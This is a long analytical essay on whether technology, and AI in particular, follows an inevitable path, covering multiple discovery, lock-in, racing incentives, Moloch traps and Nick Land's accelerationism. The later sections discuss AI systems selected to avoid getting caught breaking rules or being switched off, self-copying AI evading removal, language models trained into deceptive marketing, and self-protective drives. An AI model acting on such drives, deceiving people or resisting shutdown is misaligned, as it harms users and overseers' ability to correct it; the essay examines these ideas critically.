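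Merton thought multiple discovery was much more common than any list could show. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains one of his arguments, that scientists care so much about being first because they expect somebody else to get there. A chemist who reads that a rival has solved her problem will usually stop working on it, so the second discovery never happens. Merton also pointed out that many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death and that other people made them again.

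This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a discovery that only one person makes counts as a multiple that somebody cut short instead of as evidence against it. Merton later became more careful. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" if too few people worked on it. Barnett and colleagues quote his bold claim from 1961 without this qualification.

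Chance alone would also produce many multiple discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 264 apples would have two or more hands on them, 368 would have one, and 368 would have none. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that this pattern, called a Poisson distribution, fits almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that many possible inventions never get made, like the apples that nobody touches, and that technical progress is largely indeterminate.

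The weak point of this argument is that nobody can count inventions that were never made. Simonton estimated their number from a model, and Price's version of that model assumes that every invention is equally easy to make. If more people pursue the biggest inventions, they may miss very few of those.

A better approach is to take a whole field and count how many discoveries were made independently more than once. Clancy collects several such studies in *How common is independent discovery?* In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every new protein structure in one database, about 2.9 per cent of proteins had independent discoverers. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that somebody else reached the result first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. For American patents the figure was 0.02 per cent, but it covers only disputes over who invented something first.

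Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), so most ordinary ideas might disappear for decades. But if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

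Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biology data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* finds a much higher rate of duplicated effort among inventions that changed history. Potter took about 190 of them from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded. He found at least one such person for 105 of the inventions, and for 72 of them more than one person had succeeded or come close. He tried to exclude copying. For example, he does not count Thomas Hancock as an independent inventor of vulcanised rubber, because Hancock started work after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter admits that many of these decisions were judgement calls.

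Clancy compares scientific and technical knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk, but with branches and twigs that could easily have grown elsewhere. He thinks the main exception to this robustness is an idea whose importance people recognise only later, because few will be looking for it. Potter suspects the risk of missing such ideas is small, since his list includes some and still has a high rate of independent multiple discoveries, but he calls this weak evidence.

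Even a very high rate of independent invention would not show that the whole course of technology is fixed. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and lived in economies with demand for cheap aluminium. Their success suggests that somebody in the 1880s was bound to find the process, but it does not show that every civilisation was bound to arrive at that chemistry.

### Societies that had no contact

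Societies that did not share their knowledge are more useful for testing whether technology follows one path. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the societies of the Americas had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero, monarchs, hereditary nobles and tax collectors. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

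The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Spanish had not invented zero, which came to Europe from India through Arabic mathematics. One could also list differences just as easily, such as iron, guns and ocean-going ships.

Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures, probably toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. A lack of roads doesn't explain this, since the Maya built a paved one that ran almost straight for over sixty miles. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that porters could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llamas are a poor example, because Inca roads climbed mountains by flights of steps, where a cart would have been useless. The absence of wheelbarrows on flat ground is harder to explain.

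Barnett and colleagues could answer that carts were not efficient in Mexico, but efficiency depends on the local animals, roads and labour, so two societies can know the same device and use it quite differently. Chinese printers, for example, had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters and mostly went on carving whole pages into wooden blocks. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, and movable type spread across the continent within decades.

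Societies can meet the same need with different designs, as record-keeping shows. People invented writing independently three or four times, but the Incas kept the accounts of a large empire on knotted cords called khipu. Barnett and colleagues compare technology to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but both work like a camera. But in a human eye the nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot, whereas an octopus has its nerve fibres behind the retina and has no blind spot. Insects have a completely different kind of eye.

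Two periods in the twentieth century come closer to an experiment, because the separated groups started with the same knowledge. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists cited much less work from the other side. Judging by the titles of their papers, scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects each year until the war ended. American and Soviet mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

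These studies concern science rather than machines, and researchers may have missed fewer of the most important results. Both sides in the Cold War built hydrogen bombs, missiles and computers. But the separation lasted only decades and was never complete. If researchers could start working on different things that quickly, it is hard to believe that civilisations must follow the same order in detail.

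### How chance can settle a design

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance could decide between two designs that do the same job. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose design A or design B. Half prefer A by 2 units of value, and the other half prefer B by 2. Each purchase of a design adds 0.1 units to its value for later buyers, because mechanics learn to repair it and factories learn to make it better.

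If *a* people already have A and *b* people have B, a buyer who likes A compares 2 + 0.1*a* with 0.1*b*. She chooses A unless B is ahead by more than 20 adopters. Buyers who like B do the reverse. At first everyone buys the design they like, and the lead moves up and down at random, like the score in a coin-tossing match. Eventually one design gets 21 adopters ahead. From then on everyone buys it, even those who prefer the other, so its lead only grows. Economists call this lock-in. On average, lock-in happens after 21 × 21, or 441, buyers.

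If neither design has a head start, A wins this market about half the time. If A begins with ten customers and B with none, A's chance of winning rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent. A government could ensure that A won by ordering 21 units of it at the beginning. Without the extra 0.1 for each adopter, neither design would lock in, and each would keep about half the market.

The winner may also be the worse design. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first buyer and B is worth only 4, so everyone buys A. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 after 100 adoptions, but nobody had a reason to be B's first buyer.

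Robin Cowan (1990) describes a similar pattern in the history of nuclear reactors. The US Navy chose light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water, because they were compact enough for submarines. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, American companies already had experience with this design, and the first large civilian station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Manufacturers then sold light-water plants at low fixed prices to win orders, before other designs were ready to compete. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969, and most of the world's power reactors now use light water. Cowan argues that light water became dominant even though many engineers considered other designs better.

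Nuclear power illustrates the difference between a function and a design. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, France and Canada were all generating electricity from uranium, but with several different kinds of reactor. The industry later became locked in to light-water reactors, though not completely, since Canada kept its heavy-water reactors. It is hard to establish whether light-water reactors were better, because no other design received as much money and practice.

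The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that markets rarely get stuck with a clearly inferior design. If B would be better for everybody, its maker can give away the first few or lend buyers the money to switch. Arthur's basic model leaves this out, because its buyers cannot look ahead and nobody owns the designs. Their argument is a good objection to the claim that bad designs often win. It is weaker when two designs are about equally good, because nobody has much reason to pay for a switch.

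In Arthur's model, the stream that Barnett and colleagues describe would start on a ridge between two valleys, and a small bump could determine which one it entered. People who want to steer technology can therefore have a lot of influence at the start, but once a design has a long lead, a single buyer or company has almost none.

### Bans, substitutes and restraint

Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else is as powerful. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They also cite three older attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies censored printers but did not stop the growth of Protestantism, smugglers evaded Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and the American campaign against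 strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

Most of these cases are failures, so they have the same problem as a list of multiple discoveries. They show that bans can fail, but not how often. Even nuclear weapons are a mixed case. Nobody prevented their invention, but alliances, treaties and pressure had a large effect on which countries had them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Sweden abandoned its programme and South Africa dismantled its bombs. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

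The history of biological weapons gives some support to each side. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banned them three years later. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Companies now clone people's dogs. Many countries have banned cloning human babies, and no one is confirmed to have done it. The technique is evidently close to working in humans, and some people would probably pay for it.

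Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as an apparent counterexample but reply that it became feasible only about a generation ago and would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country any large advantage. This is reasonable, because a cloned scientist would still have to grow up and go to school, so a country that forbids cloning is not falling behind in the meantime. Cloning therefore shows that people can refuse a technology that is possible and wanted, but not that they can refuse one that would quickly make their rivals richer or stronger.

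Japan may have come closer to doing that. Its armies used large numbers of guns in the late sixteenth century, but gunmaking declined during the long peace that followed. Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Japan had few enemies at the time, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

Drago has a different answer to the point about substitutes. For a long time there was no cheap alternative to fossil fuels. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete on cost, and companies learned to make it cheaply enough that it now can. If a technology is easier to restrict when a substitute exists, people who want to restrict it can try to develop one. In Arthur's terms, the subsidies gave solar power early adopters it would not otherwise have had. Drago's argument is one of the strongest replies to Barnett and colleagues, because they treat the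 lack of a substitute as a fixed fact about a technology. But funding cannot guarantee that a good substitute exists.

Drago also complains that the argument changes. Barnett and colleagues begin by saying that technologies in general emerge once they are possible, but end by claiming only that nobody can hold back technologies with overwhelming advantages. He calls this later claim unfalsifiable. If people go without a technology, defenders of the claim can say that its advantage was not decisive, or that not enough time has passed.

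He is right about how Barnett and colleagues use the claim, but they could repair it by saying in advance what counts as an overwhelming advantage and how long a delay would prove them wrong. For example, they might predict that every country able to build AI that does most office jobs will use it within twenty years.

Drago also objects, less convincingly, that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it, yet Mechanize is recruiting engineers. But people can hasten something that would have happened anyway, and the founders say they want to do this. If engineers can bring full automation forward, though, other people can presumably delay it. Barnett and colleagues accept this, but say such efforts only delay the inevitable. Even so, a thirty-year delay could cover the rest of a fifty-year-old's career and give a society time to change its laws.

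Countries can also differ in whether they use a technology at all, not just when. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, held a referendum in 1978, and never switched it on. France had access to the same technology and came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power.

### What this means for AI

The evidence partly supports Barnett and colleagues. It suggests that technology converges on important functions as long as many people want them and are working on them. Machines that can do a great deal of paid work meet that condition, since rich companies in several countries are trying to build them. If one of those companies gave up, another would probably succeed.

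The evidence for a fixed design or date is much weaker, and the evidence for a fixed use is weaker still. Societies have put the same invention to very different uses, or left it unused for centuries. So we cannot conclude from the history of invention that every country will let AI take over entire jobs. Barnett and colleagues reach that conclusion by claiming that any nation that declined to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind its rivals.

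## How competition gives technology a direction

A country can adopt a technology it dislikes because a rival has it. Barnett and colleagues rely on this kind of pressure, which Allan Dafoe developed into a general theory in 2015. He wrote about technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path and society adapts to it. Most scholars used the term only to criticise other people's work, but Dafoe thought it covered several different claims, some of which were true.

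### Dafoe's typology and mechanism

Some of those claims are modest. One is that people can pursue political aims through the things they build, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is that large systems gain momentum. For example, once a city has been spread out for cars, it is expensive to give it a dense centre. Dafoe also includes Langdon Winner's worry that societies may drift on a "sea of unintended consequences" as they adopt one invention after another.

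These claims explain how technology can shape a society, but not why many societies would move in the same direction for centuries. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in a February 2025 interview that farming probably left the typical person worse off until the Industrial Revolution. Farming still spread across most of the world, though hardly anyone can have wanted to be worse off.

Dafoe's explanation starts from the fact that every way of life needs resources. A village can decide how to farm and what weapons to make, but to last it has to feed itself and sometimes defend itself. If a neighbouring village adopts something that brings in more food or wins more battles, that village grows. The others then have to copy it or lose land to it, even if they all prefer the old way. Dafoe's reply to the old saying that technology merely opens a door is that "it's military–economic competition that forces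 us through". He calls this theory military–economic adaptationism.

The theory also explains why scholars disagree. Those who study a single invention closely see people making choices, while those who study centuries see trends. Pinch and Bijker's cyclists, for example, could argue about wheels for nineteen years because the outcome wouldn't cause any country to lose a war. Dafoe illustrates the disagreement by imagining scientists who know that wind and thrown rocks make waves, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The colleague has found a real pattern without being able to explain how the moon causes it.

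Dafoe's main evidence is Japan's return to guns after 1853. The sea had long protected the country, but Commodore Matthew Perry's American steamships could move against the wind, and he demonstrated their cannon. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors were sending people abroad to learn Western industry. Dafoe went looking for a clear case, though, and he says most are messier. British electricity is one of those. He says Britain kept its local power systems, which suited its politics, until the Second World War made them too expensive. But Parliament voted for a national grid in 1926, so peacetime costs must explain a good part of the change.

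Competition can also have an effect before anyone loses. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel to find faults without crashing aeroplanes, and governments imagine losing a war and rearm before one starts. This makes the theory harder to test, because an imaginary threat can have the same effect as a real one. In the late 1950s American politicians called for more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

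Institutions can keep such pressure going. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, encouraged heavy spending on science with military uses and helped create a military–industrial complex. The paper cites Roland's *War and Technology* (2016) for the view that people can resist these forces. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politicians.

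### Why two developers may both hurry

Suppose two companies are developing AI, and each can be careful or fast. The first number in each cell is what company A gets, and the second is what company B gets.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

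If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast, a fast company gets 4 − 2 = 2 against a careful rival and 2 − 2 = 0 against a fast one. A careful company still gets 3 and 1. Being careful is now better whatever the rival does, so both companies are careful and neither incurs the penalty. Both would vote for this rule because it raises each company's payoff from 2 to 3.

If the regulator always caught offenders, any penalty above 1 would deter them, because going fast gains a company exactly 1 in either case. If it catches them only half the time, a penalty of 2 averages only 1, which is not enough to deter them.

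The result also depends on the payoff of 4 in the table for going fast alone. If a rushed product is likely to fail, that payoff might be only 2. Each company would then prefer to be careful as long as it expected the other to be careful too, and they might need only a way to reassure each other. People who describe AI development as a race often assume that the winner's prize is large without saying why.

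### How large the advantage has to be

In a hypothetical world of two countries, one adopts full automation and starts with 1 per cent of the world's output, while its rival refuses automation and starts with the other 99 per cent. The rival grows by 3 per cent a year. If the adopter grows by 5 per cent, its output relative to the rival's rises by a factor of 1.05/1.03 each year. It needs a 99-fold rise to catch up, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln(1.05/1.03), or about 239 years. At 10 per cent growth it takes about 70 years, and at 30 per cent about 20.

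Automation can grow from 1 per cent of the world economy to half of it without anyone in the rival country changing their mind. If automation adds two percentage points to growth, this would take 239 years, and a great deal could interrupt it in that time. The pressure to "adopt or fall behind" is therefore weak in that case, but strong if automation adds twenty-seven points.

Even in the fast case, the rival's output rises by about 80 per cent over those twenty years. It falls behind only relative to the adopter, which matters most if the adopter might use its new wealth to threaten the rival. This is why Dafoe's theory depends on military as well as economic competition.

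The rival could also wait before adopting the technology. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, the adopter is still only about a tenth of the rival's size, so the rival could adopt then and keep a large lead, provided that it learned to use the technology quickly. That may be difficult, because an army can't buy ten years of practice. The military analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez that he thinks the United States and China are competing over whose organisations can adopt AI successfully. He said they are not in an arms race over spending, since AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

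### Alexander's Moloch

The trap gets worse as the number of competitors grows. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) used the term "multipolar trap" for competition in which anyone can gain an edge by sacrificing something else that people value, so everyone eventually sacrifices it. He used Moloch, a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a metaphor for the system. He explained that picturing the system as an agent brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent" (quoted in Moontower Meta, *Notes From Moloch*).

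One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, everyone makes $700. But an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. He makes $999, the others make $699, and they soon copy him. The lake goes steadily from clean to dirty although every owner would rather have it clean.

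Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps back, and that technology would weaken all three. For example, a factory owner who wants his staff to work all night is physically limited by their need for sleep, but he could run robots until they wore out.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that people escape from these traps all the time. They usually deal with each other repeatedly, they care about more than money, and, unlike evolution, they can anticipate what is coming. Companies also find ways to stop competing, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did when they merged in 2000 after working themselves to exhaustion to beat each other.

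Repeated competition can give companies a reason to stay careful. Suppose the two AI companies play the same game every year, and each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then neither is careful again. Compared with staying careful, a company that goes fast gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If the chance of another year is always more than half, it does better by staying careful. But some developers hope to build a system so powerful that its owner would not have to worry about a next round. A developer who believes it can do this has little reason to fear retaliation.

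The number of competitors also affects how easily they can cooperate. Two companies can merge, if competition law allows it, but a thousand fish farmers are unlikely to. A farmer who switches off his filter to punish a cheat also harms everyone else, so the farmers need an inspector and fines for cheating. Lakeside towns can often arrange this, so Alexander's example is less hopeless than it looks. Cooperation is harder when the competitors are countries, because no government has authority over them.

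### Do competing companies breed selfish machines?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition would change the AI systems themselves. Companies will use many different systems, keep those that work best and build the next ones from them. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. After enough rounds of this, Hendrycks expects the most influential systems to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread and leave people worse off, whether or not they intend to.

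His evidence is that the most successful AI has become harder to inspect. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules its programmers could explain. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and language models developed abilities nobody had planned. This shows that customers and researchers preferred performance to transparency, but a machine can be hard to understand without being selfish.

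Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts AI as selfish when it helps people develop smarter systems they understand less well. By that definition, even a perfectly obedient AI can count as selfish because of how its owner uses it.

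In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich replied that not all selection makes things selfish. Wild animals had to fight for survival, but people bred dogs to get along with humans. Developers likewise choose which AI systems to copy, and they mostly choose helpful and obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive, even "slavishly pleasing its users".

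Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who research evolutionary biology and AI, doubt that breeding is so safe. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what gets copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody does. They point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animals. Developers, however, breed AI for intelligence, and people control animals largely by being more intelligent.

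Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program only chooses moves on a board. It has no way of getting the information that somebody can switch it off, whereas an AI that runs a company's computers may well have it. Boudry's point about having many breeders is more convincing. Medieval farmers and dog owners bred for different traits, which produced great variety rather than one dominant kind of dog.

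People can only select AI for the qualities they notice, so an AI that only seems useful may do as well as one that is. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects Alexander's traps with a paper by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, training raised sales by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Other language models played the audience, so real customers might be easier or harder to fool.

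Boudry concedes that AI systems copying themselves without supervision would be dangerous and hard to wipe out, because each attempt to do so would leave behind those best at evading it, as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but thinks present methods are not close to producing one.

Even if all of this is right, the breeders still compete with each other. Obedient AI would let a company replace its staff more easily than unruly AI would, and a rival that kept its staff could lose customers. So Boudry and Friederich have a good reply to the claim that AI will want power, but their reply mostly doesn't address the kind of selection Dafoe describes, which acts on companies and countries.

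### What selection needs and what would stop it

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks notes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition, so a fourth condition is that no effective coordinator exists.

| Condition | How competition over AI meets it | What would remove it |
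|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies and countries differ in how much they automate and how careful they are | A single developer, or one rule that everybody follows |
| Inheritance | Rivals copy what works, and new models build on old ones | Secrecy, such as China's long monopoly on making silk |
| Differential success | Those who automate more may gain customers, money or weapons | Penalties that cancel the gain, or conditions in which it no longer matters |
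| No effective coordinator | No authority can give orders to both the United States and China | A treaty that countries can check and enforce |

Some of these remedies are worse than others. Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which one trustworthy company supplies the whole world with AI. Selection would have very little variation to act on, but the outcome would depend on the company staying trustworthy. Secrecy stops rivals from copying a success, but it also lets whoever holds the secret pull further ahead.

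The gain stops mattering more often than one might expect. *A World of Views* (2014) describes "choice zones", which arise when people can meet a basic need so easily that survival no longer decides between the options. For example, people could choose clothes for other reasons once many kinds of cloth could keep them warm. A rich country at peace might treat some kinds of automation in the same way. It could keep human teachers even if machines taught for less, as long as the extra cost was small and no enemy was likely to exploit it.

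Selection also doesn't automatically produce endless growth. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) describes a computer model in which societies spend resources on improving their technology and on finding new problems to apply it to. Their resources can grow without limit, but this is comparatively rare and happens only if selection acts strongly on both activities. A model can't establish what happened in history, but it does show that a world can have invention and competition without a steady upward direction.

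### Acting on purpose, and worrying

Jan Kulveit, who helped introduce the idea of gradual disempowerment, argued in reply to Mechanize that its founders treat humanity's lack of coordination as permanent. He agrees that humanity does not act as one agent now, but he thinks it is becoming more capable of acting intentionally, and that an intentional civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless.

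Governments have sometimes managed this kind of coordination. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to penalize countries that stayed out by restricting trade in those chemicals with them. The agreement succeeded, but it helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were on the way. Governments have found it much harder to cut greenhouse gases, where cheating saves more money and most agreements carry no penalty.

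Kulveit's reply is weakest on the point where Barnett and colleagues are most confident. The more a country can gain by adopting AI when others don't, the larger the penalty needed to deter it, and the more countries will try to avoid that penalty. Kulveit is right that people may learn to coordinate better, which is enough to cast doubt on the word "inevitable", but he gives no evidence that they will learn in time.

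AI might help people foresee the harm from gradually ceding power to it and work out how to prevent that harm. Matthew Barnett gave this as his main reason for optimism in 2023, when he himself described such a scenario. He has since said his views have changed, though by less than Kulveit thinks.

The blogger Keller accepts much more of the determinism and draws a gloomier conclusion from it. Keller thinks how people produce things largely predicts what their society is like. For example, rice growers have to share irrigation, while a family can grow wheat by itself, and governments that live off oil or minerals tend to neglect their citizens. If machines did all the work, governments would not need their citizens' labour either, and Keller does not want to rely on rulers' kindness.

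Some of this evidence is thin. A study of Chinese rice and wheat farmers measured individualism by asking people to draw circles for themselves and their friends, then comparing the sizes. Oil has not ruined Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil. But Norway also supports Keller's main advice that how a society reaches an outcome matters even if the outcome is fixed, because a country with good institutions may cope with a change that would ruin one without them.

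Keller's own example is the British Empire, which was too expensive to last. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Someone in Punjab in 1947 could have believed that independence was inevitable and still had good reason to care how it happened.

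## The accelerationist arguments from capital and from physics

Dafoe attributes the direction of technology to competition between people, who may all dislike where it leads. Nick Land and the founders of e/acc go further and treat the growth of intelligence as the purpose of the whole process. Land argues from how capital works, and the e/acc founders argue from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

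### Land on capital and intelligence

Land made his argument in essays and blog posts from the 1990s to the 2010s, and it can be summarized in four steps. First, capital and technology make each other grow. Second, they begin as a means to human ends but become an end in themselves. Third, the process behaves like an intelligence. Fourth, any intelligence has to want more intelligence, so the process leads to machines that improve themselves.

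In *Teleoplexy*, an essay published by the press Urbanomic, Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's point that people often produce more by making tools first. Suppose a woman catches ten fish a day by hand, eats eight and dries two. After twenty days she has saved enough to live for five days while she weaves a net. If the net brings in thirty fish a day, she can save twenty-two, so she can store food for another five days of toolmaking in less than two days. Land concludes that once this loop is running, technology and economics are hardly separate, and he calls the combination "techonomic".

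That is a fair description of how economies grow, but the second step is more doubtful. The woman can stop making nets when she has enough fish, whereas the circuit Land describes has no stopping point, because "it grows in order to grow". Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* discusses a 2013 blog post in which Land defended this reversal of means and ends. Most people think capitalism is for feeding people and giving them some freedom, and they object when making money takes over from those purposes. Land welcomes the takeover, and he calls the human priorities it pushes aside "monkey business".

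In the United States, household consumption accounts for about two-thirds of the economy and investment for roughly a fifth, which does not look much like growth for its own sake. Companies build most of their machines because they expect somebody to buy what the machines make. Land could answer that consumption only serves to keep people working, as fruit serves a plant by getting birds to carry its seeds. But then high consumption and high investment would both support his theory, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

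For the third step, Land can draw on Friedrich Hayek, whom Lê brings up in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* when asking about Land's conception of capitalism. In Hayek's best-known example, from 1945, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. The market has in a sense solved a problem that no single person understood. In his essay "Meltdown", Land imagines markets learning to manufacture intelligence while politicians try to gain control. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* that Land has long believed that "capitalism is AI".

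Hayek's example shows that a market can process information, but not that it has an aim, because the same rise in the price of tin saves the metal for food cans or for weapons, depending on who is paying. Prices carry information about what people want and can afford, so if nobody wanted anything, there would be no prices for the supposed intelligence to process. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's philosophy, also questions whether capital has broken away from human subjectivity as completely as Land claims.

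Land's most famous statement of the idea is in "Machinic Desire" (1993), where he calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. Taken literally, this requires a later event to cause an earlier one, and Land gives no evidence that this happens. A more ordinary reading is that an imagined future affects the present, as when investors pay for data centres because they expect powerful AI. But their expectation exists now, and it may be wrong.

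### The orthogonality thesis

Even if capital builds intelligent machines, Land still has to show that they will pursue more intelligence above everything else. Most people who study the risks of AI deny this. They accept the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program maximises, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

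Land replied in a post called "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length. He starts from an argument his opponents accept, made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself, work efficiently, gather resources and be creative. These "Omohundro drives" are normally means to something else. Land claims that they are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value". He means that everything creatures want for its own sake is an overgrown version of something that once helped them survive.

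This may well be true of where values come from. Parents' love for their children probably evolved because it helped to spread the parents' genes. But people also love adopted children, who do not carry their genes, and most would not stop if they learned how the feeling evolved. So evolution, which selected only for reproduction, produced minds with many other final goals, which supports the orthogonality thesis.

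Pollack, who describes himself as being with the monkeys, replies that if Land is right that there are no purposes outside nature, then nothing obliges anyone to put intelligence first either, and he is free to choose human happiness or loving his neighbour. He suspects that the only way to a higher purpose is through God, but his reply does not depend on that.

Land makes another argument in a post called "Will-to-Think". His opponents imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders and opposes them, and they expect an intelligent machine to protect its goals in the same way. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing would be self-defeating, because anyone who reasons about whether to trust reason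 is already relying on it.

The new pill is a much better test, since a machine redesigning itself might not know what it would end up wanting. But Gandhi has a good reason to refuse it. If he cares about peace, a small chance of becoming a brilliant murderer may outweigh everything he could do with the extra intelligence. He uses his reason to work this out, but that doesn't mean he values reason above everything else, just as someone who uses a torch to look for her keys doesn't want light more than the keys. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) accuses positions like Land's of making themselves immune to reasons. That complaint is fair here, because under this argument anyone who objects has already conceded by thinking of the objection.

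*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent restatement of Land's case, drops the claim that reason alone can dictate a mind's goals. It argues that when intelligent agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals already involve becoming more intelligent have a systematic advantage. If this process has an end point, it will be "intelligence optimization itself" rather than human morality or paperclips (the usual example of a pointless goal).

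This version is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and implies little about which will be common. However, a machine that wants intelligence for its own sake may have only a small advantage over one that wants paperclips but understands that it must first outcompete its rivals. Until it has won, the second machine has the same reason to spend everything on becoming smarter. Selection can distinguish between them only if the second machine makes paperclips too early or its goal changes along the way.

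Selection does not always favour intelligence. A young sea squirt has a simple brain that helps it find a place to live. Once it has attached itself to a rock, it absorbs most of that brain, because the brain uses energy and the animal now has little use for it. Competition between AI companies may reward intelligence for a long time, but whether it always will depends on how much each further improvement costs and earns.

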